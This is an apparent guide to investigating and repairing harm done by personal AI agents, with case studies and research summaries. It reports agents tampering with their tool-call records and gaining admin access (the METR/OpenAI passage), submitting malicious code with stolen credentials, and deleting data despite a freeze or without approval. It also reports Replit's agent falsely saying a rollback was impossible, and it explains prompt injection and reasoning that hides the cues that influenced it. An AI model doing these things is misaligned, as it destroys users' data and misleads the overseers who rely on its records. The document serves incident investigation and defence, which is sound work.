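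An operator with a single agent can use the same test by picking ten emails from the trash at random and looking for the tool call that deleted each one. If three have no matching call, there is probably another session to find, or another copy of the agent.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. METR's analysts looked for places where an agent had seen the time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times in between. They checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

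No team could have read all this in six days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR used about $400,000 worth. The model went through every transcript twelve times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time and rating what it found from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model followed up on the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and the investigators read selected passages themselves.

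The model made mistakes that took some time to discover. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Since the same model had taken part in the attack, METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators on purpose.

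Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls that an agent had tampered with. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". The agents had learned to interfere with the software that ran their tool calls. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It also could not be sure that the message board was intact, because agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by 19 July and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July.

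A personal agent that can run shell commands often has the same permissions on the computer as the harness, so it may be able to change its own session record. If the record disagrees with an outside service, the operator should not assume the service is wrong. Nothing in the published accounts of Baude's or Yue's case suggests tampering.

### A proposed standard for session logs

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a common log format that would make it easier to trace an effect to the session behind it. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in such tools. Each session would produce a log with an identifier, the name and version of the harness, and a list of timestamped events. A tool call and its result would share an identifier. When the work is finished, a separate program would sign a statement that names the outcome,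 such as a code change, and lists the sessions that contributed to it, with a checksum for each log.

An investigator could then look up the code change and find the right sessions. The design also keeps the logs and the signing key out of reach of the agent's tools, so the agent couldn't secretly change the logs afterwards. But Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature does not show that a log is complete or true. If an agent falsified a result before it was logged, as some did in the OpenAI tests, the program would sign the false version.

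The format makes the link from a subagent's session to its parent optional, but a standard meant for investigations should probably require it. Kainan and Hershman do not report any use of the system in practice, and most of their examples come from software companies, so for now the operator of a personal agent has to trace these links by hand.

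## Finding the cause, and what the agent's own explanation is worth

A cause of an incident is anything whose change would have prevented the unwanted action. By this definition almost every incident has several. In the invented example of the Archive folder, the signed lease would probably have survived any of these changes:

- The operator asks the agent only to sort the files by year.
- The compaction summary keeps "Ask me before you delete anything", and the main agent passes it on to the subagent.
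- The deletion command compares the contents of files instead of looking for "copy" in their names.
- The harness holds every deletion until the operator approves it.

Each harmful effect needs its own list of causes. The backup job at 13:00 did not contribute to the deletion, but without it the lease would still be on the backup drive.

The definition is very broad. It counts the operator's purchase of a computer as a cause, because the lease would have survived without it. In practice, the causes worth finding are the ones somebody can change. The definition can also mislead an operator who considers only one change at a time. If the summary had kept the instruction but the main agent had still left it out of the subagent's task, the lease would be gone anyway, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the summary didn't matter.

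### A framework for causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts causes into three groups. It draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, where investigators trace an accident from someone's mistake back to the conditions and organisation behind it.

| Group | What it covers | Information it requires | What an operator usually has |
|---|---|---|---|
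| System factors | Training data and feedback, training methods, the system prompt, the harness | System prompts, logs from the harness's components, the developer's documentation and change logs | The harness's logs and release notes, but little about the model's training |
| Contextual factors | The wording of the task, the tools, the information the agent found | User messages, outside material, tool versions, permissions and errors | Most of it |
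| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | Reasoning, responses and actions | The actions, and whatever reasoning the provider exposes |

Reasoning, actions and timestamps can also help identify causes in the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for flaws that an investigator can observe in the agent's behaviour, without assuming that the model thinks like a person.

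A cognitive error is the closest of the three to the harm, but it arises from system and contextual factors. In a prompt injection, for example, a web page contains hidden instructions, the harness fails to filter them out, and the model treats them as a request. Identifying both causes is useful because the operator can block the page and the developer can improve the filter.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. Public information suggested factors in all three groups, but it did not show whether Copilot had failed to tell the commands hidden in the email from the user's requests, or had recognised them and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need detailed logs and the model's reasoning to diagnose the failure more rigorously.

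An operator can rarely trace misbehavior to the model's training, which is hard even for developers. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. An operator can still check whether the model or harness changed shortly before the incident. OpenClaw's session record shows when the model changes during a session.

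### Tests for seven possible causes

AI Investigations advises writing down what evidence would distinguish the possible explanations, instead of choosing the one that feels right. The table lists such evidence for seven common explanations, more than one of which can be true.

| Possible cause | What the record would show | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | A request that someone could reasonably read as asking for the action | A clear instruction not to take the action |
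| Instruction lost in compaction | The instruction, then a compaction summary without it, then the action | The action came first, or the instruction was still in the summary or another text the model received |
| Excess permission | An action using access that the task didn't need | The task required the same access |
| Prompt injection | Outside material, read before the action, that asks for it | No outside material reached the session or its memory files before the action |
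| Harmful add-on | An add-on whose instructions or code led to the action | The add-on was not installed or available at the time |
| Faulty tool | A correct call with an effect that its arguments didn't ask for | The effect matches the arguments |
| Model overreach | The model had the relevant limits, nothing asked for the action, and it acted anyway | Another source for the action, or evidence that the limits never reached the model |

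**Compaction.** The quickest test is whether the action came before or after the compaction. If it came after, the operator also has to check whether the instruction could have reached the model another way, such as through a memory file. In the version of OpenClaw that Gruber and Hilgert studied, the session index sometimes listed the workspace files that the harness had inserted into the system prompt, but this list may be missing or describe only the latest state.

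Excess permission explains why the agent could act, but not why it did. It is still often the most useful cause to find, because the operator can fix it without understanding the model. The settings backups can show whether the permission was new.

To check for prompt injection, the operator should look for a detail that appears in both the outside text and the agent's action. If a web page contains an email address and the agent then sends a contract to that address, another explanation is unlikely. Suspicious text with instructions unrelated to the action is not its cause. Injection is hard to rule out completely because the text may have been in an image or in a memory file from weeks earlier.

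OpenClaw's skills are files of instructions for using the agent's tools. Gruber and Hilgert found that the session index can contain a snapshot of the available skills, with their locations on disk and the text the harness gave the model. An operator can compare this text with the current skill files, which may have changed since. The runtime log sometimes lists the tools available at the start of a run, which can reveal a tool that someone has since removed.

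**Faulty tools.** In September 2026, Claude Code deleted a developer's files when a cleanup meant for an old test folder followed links to live files elsewhere. Whether the cleanup tool was faulty depends on its documented behavior. If the documentation included a warning about such links, the better explanation is that the agent didn't check for them.

**Overreach.** An operator usually reaches this explanation by ruling out the others. It is hard to prove because OpenClaw doesn't keep the full context window. The best evidence would be a clear instruction shortly before the action, with no compaction in between, or reasoning in which the model mentions the instruction and then goes ahead anyway.

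### Applying the tests to Yue's inbox

The accepted explanation for the deletions in Yue's inbox is that the agent lost her instruction during compaction. AI Investigations notes that this is Yue's own reconstruction. The same workflow had run well for weeks on her small test inbox, which supports her explanation because a small inbox is less likely to trigger compaction. However, the two inboxes presumably differed in content as well as size. If the session record shows that the first deletion came before the compaction, compaction can't have caused it.

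Yue also wondered whether she had missed a "be proactive" instruction when she deleted such instructions before the incident. She called this "the part I haven't figured out yet", according to Windows Central. To test this, she could search a saved copy of everything the harness might have given the model, including skills and memory files. If she found a leftover instruction, she would still need to check whether it had been there during the weeks when the test inbox went well, because in that case it could not explain the difference on its own.

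The cause could also have been compaction combined with a leftover instruction. Deleting "be proactive" doesn't tell an agent to wait. If the compaction removed the only instruction to wait, even a mild suggestion to take initiative might have been enough to make the agent act.

The other candidates vary in how well they fit:

- **Ambiguous instruction** is unlikely, because Yue had asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until she said so.
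- **Prompt injection** is possible in principle, since an inbox is full of text written by other people, but nothing in the published accounts points to it.
- **A harmful add-on** is also possible, but the accounts don't list the agent's skills.
- **A faulty tool** is unlikely, because the commands in her screenshots were meant to clear out old mail.
- **Overreach** remains possible. If her message "Do not do that" reached the model before some of the later deletions, the earlier compaction can't fully explain those deletions.

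The only cause that the published accounts establish is that the agent had more permission than it needed. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require permission to read mail but not to trash it. With read-only access, the agent could not have deleted her emails through that account, whatever happened to her instruction.

### Why a replay proves little

It is tempting to give the agent the same request again and see whether it does the same thing. Gruber and Hilgert identify three reasons why the result may differ:

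- **Sampling.** The model chooses its words partly at random, so it may choose different tool calls for the same prompt.
- **Changed context.** Memory files, settings and other material in the context window may have changed.
- **Changed outside services.** A website or mail server may return something different.

All three would affect a replay of Yue's case. Hundreds of emails were no longer in her inbox, and the agent had added a new rule to its memory file. A replay would therefore test an agent with different instructions on a different inbox.

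Repeating a tool call is more reliable than repeating the request. In Gruber and Hilgert's tests, the files and folders that ordinary software created stayed the same from run to run, while the model's reasoning, tool choices and notes varied. In the lease example, the operator can restore an earlier version of the folder to a separate location and run the `find` command there with `-print` instead of `-delete`. This lists the files the original command would have removed but leaves them in place.

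To study the model's behaviour, the operator needs many runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with test data and no real credentials. A few runs can easily miss an occasional problem. If an agent deletes files without asking in 5 percent of runs, 20 runs have a 36 percent chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of showing no such deletion. It takes 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

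Sandbox trials are most useful for comparing two versions of the same situation. Suppose an operator runs an agent 20 times with the original compaction summary, which left out an instruction, and the agent deletes files without asking in 9 of the runs. With the instruction restored, it does so in 1 of 20. If the instruction made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 comparisons.

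This result would show that the missing instruction makes the deletion more likely in the sandbox. It would make the same explanation more plausible for the real incident but could not prove it, because the real context may have contained something the sandbox lacked. The operator should change only one thing at a time and use the same versions of the model and harness, if they are still available. Asking the agent to explain itself during the trials would be another change, and *From Plausible to Actionable*, discussed below, warns that doing so may influence the model's decisions.

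### What the agent's explanation can and can't offer

When an operator asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a new explanation based on whatever is in its context window at that point. The explanation can still be useful, because the agent may point to a command or message that the operator overlooked and can then check in the record.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of themselves help to predict their behaviour, which is a reason to take these explanations seriously. But an explanation that helps predict what a model will usually do may still be wrong about why it took one particular action.

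Models can also find faults in their own work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which models had taken a clearly illogical step without admitting it. The same models then checked their answers for illogical steps in a separate chat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged all 13 questions that had a human-confirmed error, but it also wrongly flagged 40 others. An operator can use such a review to decide where to look, but most of what the model flags may be harmless.

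The main argument against relying on an agent's explanation is that the model has no access to the process that produced its action. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model generates an explanation in the same way as any other output. The explanation may also be coherent but misleading because the model is agreeing with the user or making something up.

An agent's explanations may be least reliable in complicated situations. *TriEx* (2026) compared game-playing agents' explanations of their moves with the state of the game. Most explanations were faithful in the opening round of betting, when the players had little information. Many more were rationalisations in later rounds, when there were shared cards and a longer betting history. These rationalisations contradicted the facts, gave implausible reasons or left out beliefs that mattered to the decision. A long session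 with several tools is arguably more like the later rounds.

An agent's description of its own state can also depend on wording. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their distress from 1 to 7 with every tool call. One tool supposedly cleared "accumulated state" and restored a neutral baseline, but it did nothing. After using it, the models rated their distress 1.17 points lower on average, although they were no closer to finishing. When Szeider told the models in separate runs to ignore such language and report only on their progress, the effect persisted in two of the four.

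Szeider tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, all of which now have successors. The study also examined reports of a state, not explanations of an action. It is still relevant when an agent explains a deletion by saying it panicked, because that also reports a state.

The agent's apology to Yue shows how a question can shape the answer. She asked whether it remembered her request not to act without her approval, and added that it seemed to have been deleting her emails. According to Hindustan Times, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it."

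This reply doesn't show whether the model had Yue's instruction when it started deleting, so it doesn't contradict her explanation that the agent had lost it. The model could have given the same answer without any other record of the instruction, because her question contained it. It may also have found the instruction by reading the session history.

Talking to the agent also changed the evidence. The agent told Yue that it had already added a rule about approval to MEMORY.md, so anyone examining that file later would have to separate the new text from what was there during the incident.

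### Replit's wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and said it had panicked when database queries came back empty.

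The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, according to his posts from 18 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). He then reported that "the rollback did work". SaaStr confirms in its own account that the agent's claim was false and writes that it "nearly prevented data recovery".

SaaStr's account calls this a lie, but it also suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups and rollbacks. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that the agent lacked the proper documents. A model without this information could give a confident wrong answer without trying to deceive anyone.

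Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. A 2026 copy of Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* also describes snapshots that include connected databases. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

The agent's explanation of why it deleted the data is harder to check. SaaStr's account repeats the claim that the agent "panicked" after seeing empty results, but puts the word in quotation marks. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the empty results came just before the deletion, let alone whether they influenced it.

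The published accounts point to a more useful cause. SaaStr writes that development work and live data shared a single database, so the agent could destroy business records while building the app. Replit responded by separating the two. Separate databases would have protected the live data whether the model misread the empty results, ignored the freeze or did something else.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

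Reasoning that a model writes before an action is better evidence than an explanation it writes afterwards, because the operator's questions can't have influenced it. But the earlier reasoning may still leave out whatever led the model to act.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions and looked for cases where a hint influenced the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, detailed explanation can still be incomplete.

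*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which misleading hints had influenced 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer (by subtraction) | about 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in nearly nine out of ten cases, but the answer did so in only about a third. This suggests that an operator should read the reasoning in the session record and not rely on the chat. The figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025, because the studies used different models.

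A further problem with personal agents is that much of what influences them arrives through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model information about a person's preferences, such as their political views. The information appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, as either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history.

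The researchers then looked at answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to follow it. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool result than when it came from a user message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between user messages and tool results.

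The experiment involved opinions, not harmful actions, and the researchers wrote the tool calls themselves. Another model judged the reasoning, and a second judge largely agreed with it. Even so, the finding matters for prompt injection, because hidden instructions usually reach an agent through emails, web pages and other tool results. The operator can't conclude that such an instruction had no effect just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

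Neither of these 2026 studies tested the closed models that many personal agents use. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw receives only summaries of the reasoning from models such as Claude and Gemini, so details in the full text could be missing. They still found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash insightful.

The agent's reasoning is most useful when it mentions what influenced the agent. If the reasoning quotes an instruction from a web page and the agent carries it out in the next tool call, the operator has a strong lead. If the reasoning mentions nothing unusual, the operator still has to search the tool results.

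### When and how to ask the agent

AI Investigations advises against asking the agent for its reasons in the first hours, because the answer could contaminate the record and the operator's memory of events. Before asking, the operator should save the records, build the timeline and write down the possible causes. The answer is then easier to check and less likely to become the only explanation the operator considers.

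The question should never go into the original session. It is safer to ask it in a new session with a copy of the relevant records, taking the same precautions as with any second model that reads them. This loses little, because the original agent would also have to work mainly from the text in its context window. It might have access to encrypted reasoning from earlier in the session, but that would not guarantee a truthful explanation.

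Questions to the model should not suggest a cause or accuse it of anything. It is better to ask it for entries in the record than for its motives.

| Leading question | Better wording |
|---|---|
| "Do you remember that I told you to wait?" | "List every instruction about when to act, with the identifier of each entry." |
| "Did the compaction make you forget?" | "Compare the instructions before and after this compaction entry. List any differences." |
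| "Did that web page trick you?" | "List any instructions in the tool results, and where each one appears." |
| "Why did you panic?" | "List the tool calls and results in the ten entries before the deletion." |

If the operator still wants an explanation, they can make a neutral request, such as "Give several possible explanations for this tool call. For each, cite the entries that support it and those that count against it." Asking again in new sessions, with the question reworded but the entries in the same order, shows how stable the answers are. The operator should give little weight to an explanation that changes with the wording, and even a consistent one may still be wrong.

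The operator can also test the model by asking, in an accusing tone, about an action they know was harmless. For example, they could ask "Why did you move this file without permission?" about a move they had clearly requested. If the model apologises and invents a reason, an apology for the real incident is no better as evidence. The operator should save every question and answer separately from the original records, with the time and the name of the model.

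## Repairing the damage

Each harmful action on the timeline needs its own repair. The operator can undo some actions completely, can only offset the effects of others with a compensating action, and cannot remedy the rest.

### Three kinds of action

*Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that work by clicking and typing, classifies actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form, leaves no trace once it is undone. A compensatable action has lasting effects outside the program, but a second action can offset them. An irreversible action, such as deleting an account's archives or completing a financial settlement, permanently changes an outside system or the physical world.

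Whether damage is reversible depends on preparation as much as on the agent's action. If the agent deletes an archive, the operator can restore it from last night's backup, losing only the changes made since. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible. Reversibility can also change with time. An email in the trash may be easy to restore for a month, after which the mail service deletes it permanently.

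Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. There is a full record of the earlier state, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The person making the repair can put that state back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A private file in a folder with version history usually meets all three. A completed bank transfer fails the second, because the bank or the payee has to cooperate. An email to the wrong person fails the third, because restoring a backup doesn't change what the recipient has read.

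Sorting real actions is harder than these conditions suggest. Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs, drafted labels on a five-level scale for 536 tools that agents use. Sufi then reviewed a sample. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so the figures don't show which labels are right. Some ratings differed because of who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have noticed the change. An operator should consider both, and treat a doubtful action as harder to undo until a test shows otherwise.

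### Methods of recovery and their deadlines

Most of the time limits below start at the harmful action, not when the operator notices it, so the repair with the shortest deadline comes first. Copying the evidence still comes before any repair that can wait.

| Damage | Method of recovery | Time limit, with its date | Mistake that closes it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local files | Trash, a backup, or a coding agent's checkpoint | Claude Code's file snapshots: about 30 days (September 2026) | Saving new files to the same disk |
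| Synced cloud files | The service's list of deleted files, or its version history | iCloud Drive: 30 days, by Davidov's account (February 2026). Google Drive's trash: 30 days (2025) | Emptying the service's trash to free space |
| Mail | Moving messages out of the trash | Gmail: 30 days (2025) | Choosing "Delete forever" |
| Code repositories | `git reflog`, another person's copy, or the host's restore page | Git: 30 days by default for work that no branch still contains. GitHub: 90 days for a deleted repository (2025) | Deleting the local folder and downloading a fresh copy |
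| Databases | A snapshot, or a backup plus the log of later changes | As far back as the backups go | Letting the next backup replace the last good one |
| Sent messages | Cancelling or deleting the message, then a correction | Gmail's "Undo": up to 30 seconds. WhatsApp's "Delete for everyone": about two days (2025) | Choosing "Delete for me" in WhatsApp, which removes only the sender's copy |
| Payments | Cancelling while pending, a recall by the bank, or a refund | Depends on the bank and type of payment, and may be very short | Waiting for a pending payment to settle |
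| Public posts | Deleting the post, then a correction | Usually none for deletion, but copies may already exist | Leaving the post up while drafting the correction |

The 2025 entries are the oldest, so an operator should confirm them on the provider's help pages before relying on them. Paid and business accounts often have different limits.

Git mainly helps recover work that someone has committed, meaning saved as a version. If an agent discards uncommitted edits, `git reflog` won't list them, and the operator has to look in the text editor's history or a backup.

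### Nick Davidov's photos

In February 2026 Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist in the San Francisco area, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to organise his wife's desktop. It asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. By his account the agent then tried to rename a folder and deleted it by accident. The folder held all the photos his wife had taken with her camera in 15 years. His post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, lists the places where he looked for them:

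- **The Trash** was no use, because the agent had deleted the folder through the terminal. Deleting a file in the Mac's Finder moves it to the Trash, but a command such as `rm` removes it directly.
- **iCloud Drive** had already synced the new arrangement of folders, so the photos had disappeared there too.
- **Time Machine**, the Mac's backup program, would probably have solved the problem, but his wife's computer didn't have it set up.
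- **Disk recovery tools** found nothing.

He then called Apple, and support staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that retrieves files no longer on iCloud Drive. He said Apple keeps those files for 30 days. Tens of thousands of files were still loading when he wrote the post, so it's unclear from the post whether he recovered every photo.

Syncing had deleted the folder from iCloud too, but it was also why Apple still had a copy. The family could not have recovered the folder from Apple if it had been outside iCloud Drive or if they had noticed the loss five weeks later. Davidov had approved deleting only temporary files, and that approval did not affect the recovery.

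An operator in his position should pause syncing on every device, then open the storage service's website on a different computer and look for a page of deleted files, which can be separate from the ordinary trash folder. If there is no such page, he should call support before trying recovery software. Searching the disk can take hours and may write to it, while the provider's copy doesn't depend on the disk.

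### A backup that failed

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* because the finished edit had disappeared. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

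The agent's role is in dispute. TV4 first said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later said that no AI agent had acted independently, and the channel finally attributed the loss to human error at Mastiff, "not AI" (The Insider, *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*). Nobody has reported the agent's purpose, although Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* suggests it was file management.

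The backup should have restored the files, whoever deleted them. Lindqvist blamed a failed backup system, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*. The raw footage survived, so the company can make the season again, but it lost the editing, which Aftonbladet put at several hundred days of work. The premiere moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

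Davidov had no backup of his own and recovered files through a retention period he hadn't known about. Mastiff had a backup system that somebody was presumably relying on. An operator can't tell from a settings page whether a backup works. The simplest test is to restore a few files to a different folder and open them, ideally before an agent gets access to the originals. Both original material, such as footage or scanned receipts, and the work built from it need copies.

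### Why undeleting often fails on a solid-state drive

Recovery software can often find deleted files on an older hard disk, but a solid-state drive clears freed space on its own. It has to erase a whole block before it can rewrite any part of it, and erasing is slow, so it tries to erase unused blocks in advance.

When a file is deleted, the operating system uses a command called TRIM to mark the space it occupied as unused. Many drives then return zeros for that space, even if they have not physically erased it yet. Recovery software has to read the data through the drive, so it gets nothing useful. Disk encryption, which is standard on many recent laptops, defeats most attempts to recover the data directly from the memory chips.

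Davidov didn't say what kind of drive his wife's computer had, but his result is what one would expect from a modern Mac. Recovery is more likely from a hard disk, a memory card or an external drive whose connection doesn't pass on TRIM commands. If one of those holds the only copy, it is worth disconnecting the device immediately and getting professional help.

### What checkpoints restore

Some coding agents save earlier versions of the files they edit. Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every user prompt, and the command `/rewind` opens a list of these checkpoints. The user can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, as of 22 September 2026, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one.

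Checkpoints cover only changes made through the agent's file-editing tools. They omit several others:

- **Shell commands.** If the agent deletes or moves a file with a command in the terminal, `/rewind` can't bring it back.
- **Most subagents.** Rewinding restores a subagent's edits only in one special case, a skill that runs in the foreground as part of the user's own turn.
- **Linked files.** Claude Code skips symbolic links and hard links, which are extra names for files that may be stored elsewhere. It shows a warning with the number it skipped.
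- **Changes from elsewhere.** Checkpoints usually miss the user's own edits and those of other sessions, unless they affect files that the current session also edited.

*Checkpointing (Beta)*, the documentation for another coding agent, CodeBuddy, describes the same gap for shell commands. So does Anthropic's *File checkpointing*, which covers agents that developers build on Claude (as of December 2025).

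This is a serious gap, because agents commonly delete files through the shell. In the invented example of the Archive folder, a checkpoint system like Claude Code's would have missed the deletion of the signed lease, both because a subagent deleted it and because it used the shell command `find`. Davidov's photos were also lost through a terminal command. Checkpoints are much more useful when an agent has rewritten a document or a program badly, since agents normally use their editing tools for that.

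After a successful rewind, the operator should still list what it did not restore, because the command restores what it tracked and can leave everything else as the agent left it. Restoring the files but not the conversation also makes it easier to see what the agent did.

### Journals, versions and compensating transactions

The methods in the table rest on a few ideas that database engineers worked out long before language models. A journal is a list of operations that a system writes down before carrying them out. If each entry includes the old value, someone can work backwards through the list and restore everything. An agent's session record usually lacks the old values. For example, the entry `rm notes.txt` shows that the agent tried to delete the notes, but doesn't contain them.

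Each change to versioned data creates a new version instead of overwriting the old one, so the user can undo a change by restoring an earlier version. Baude recovered his lecture notes this way through Dropbox.

When a job spans several systems that have no shared history, the repair can follow the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. Each step of a saga has a matching compensating step, and if the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel for the same dates, and then emails the itinerary to a colleague. The repair is to send the colleague a correction, cancel the hotel, and then cancel the flight. This doesn't restore the original state, because the colleague has read two emails and the airline may keep a fee.

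*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that adapt this idea to agents. In SagaLLM, a model writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse.

The compensating step often has to be ready before the action runs. For example, *CoAgent* (2026) notes that dropping a database destroys the information needed to rebuild it. *CoAgent* divides every tool into a part that saves what an undo would need, a part that performs the action, and a part that reverses it. It marks external mail and payments as unrecoverable because no reversing part can be written for them.

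Few agents offer a way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found one in only 27. It also warns that a system may repeat external actions after a restart instead of compensating for them. A compensating action, such as a refund, can be repeated in the same way, so the operator should record each one in the response log before starting the next.

Rewinding a conversation does not undo its effects outside the chat. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which the harness can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which the harness can restore only in part. If an operator rewinds a chat to before the agent sent an email, the recipient still has the email but the agent no longer has a record of it.

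### Restoring without losing later work

Restoring an old version can erase anything that people added after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone had legitimately changed after an agent's edit. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot brought back the original text but erased the later work. A second method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. A third compared the saved, damaged and current versions and merged them. It kept the later work when the person's and the agent's changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for a person to resolve.

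Databases have the same problem. In another test, dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent started, but it also deleted a row that someone else had since added to the table. Some standard undo commands also don't fully restore the earlier state. For example, the documented way of undoing a Git commit did not restore the markers of an unfinished merge.

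It is therefore safer to restore into a separate folder or database, compare the restored version with the current one, and copy across only what is missing. This takes more disk space and time, but it keeps the damaged version available in case the restored one is worse.

### AIR: an agent that repairs its own incidents

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) built a system that detects incidents while an agent is working and has the same agent repair them. They presented it in *AIR* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning and describe it as the first incident response framework for language model agents.

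The system relies on rules that a developer writes in advance, mostly in plain English. Each rule has a name, a trigger, a check and a remedy. In one example, the trigger is the tool that runs Python code. The check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory. The remedy is to delete the copy and then confirm that no other sensitive files remain exposed there.

AIR works through the following steps:

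1. **Detection.** After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches that tool. The agent evaluates each check using the current state of its environment, the latest result and some recent context.
2. **Containment and recovery.** If a check is met, the agent follows the remedy, using its ordinary tools. It first stops the harm and then restores a safe state. AIR then ends the original task.
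3. **Prevention.** The agent writes a new rule describing the risky plan that led to the incident. From then on, AIR compares the agent's plans with this rule and blocks a match before any tool runs.

Detection comes only after a tool call has finished, so AIR can't interrupt a single command that deletes thousands of files.

Xiao and colleagues tested three types of GPT-5 agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They based the rules on each benchmark's risk categories and judged the outcomes by hand. The table adds up their results by category.

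| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Recurrence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 counted | 535 |
| Simulated home | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

For one category of coding errors, the results show 25 successful preventions but only 19 detected incidents, and the explanation for the low detection count doesn't fully account for this. The overall results are still strong. AIR also raised no false alarms in 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, though the browser agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks. Containment and recovery took 10 to 26 seconds on average, depending on the agent, and the checks made safe tasks about 40 percent slower.

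Xiao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. When they deleted the written remedies and left the agent to work out its own repair, the success rate fell from 92.3 to 81.0 percent in the simulated home and from 97.7 to 76.6 percent in the browser. The repairs also took roughly 30 percent longer.

AIR's preventive rules were tested on sampled tasks in three rounds. The code agent caused 54 incidents in 100 tasks in the first round, which had no such rules. It caused 6 with the rules from that round, and none after another revision. The household agent's incidents fell from 67 to 5 to 2. The rounds seem to have used the same tasks, so the results show that AIR prevents repeat incidents but are weaker evidence that it prevents new ones.

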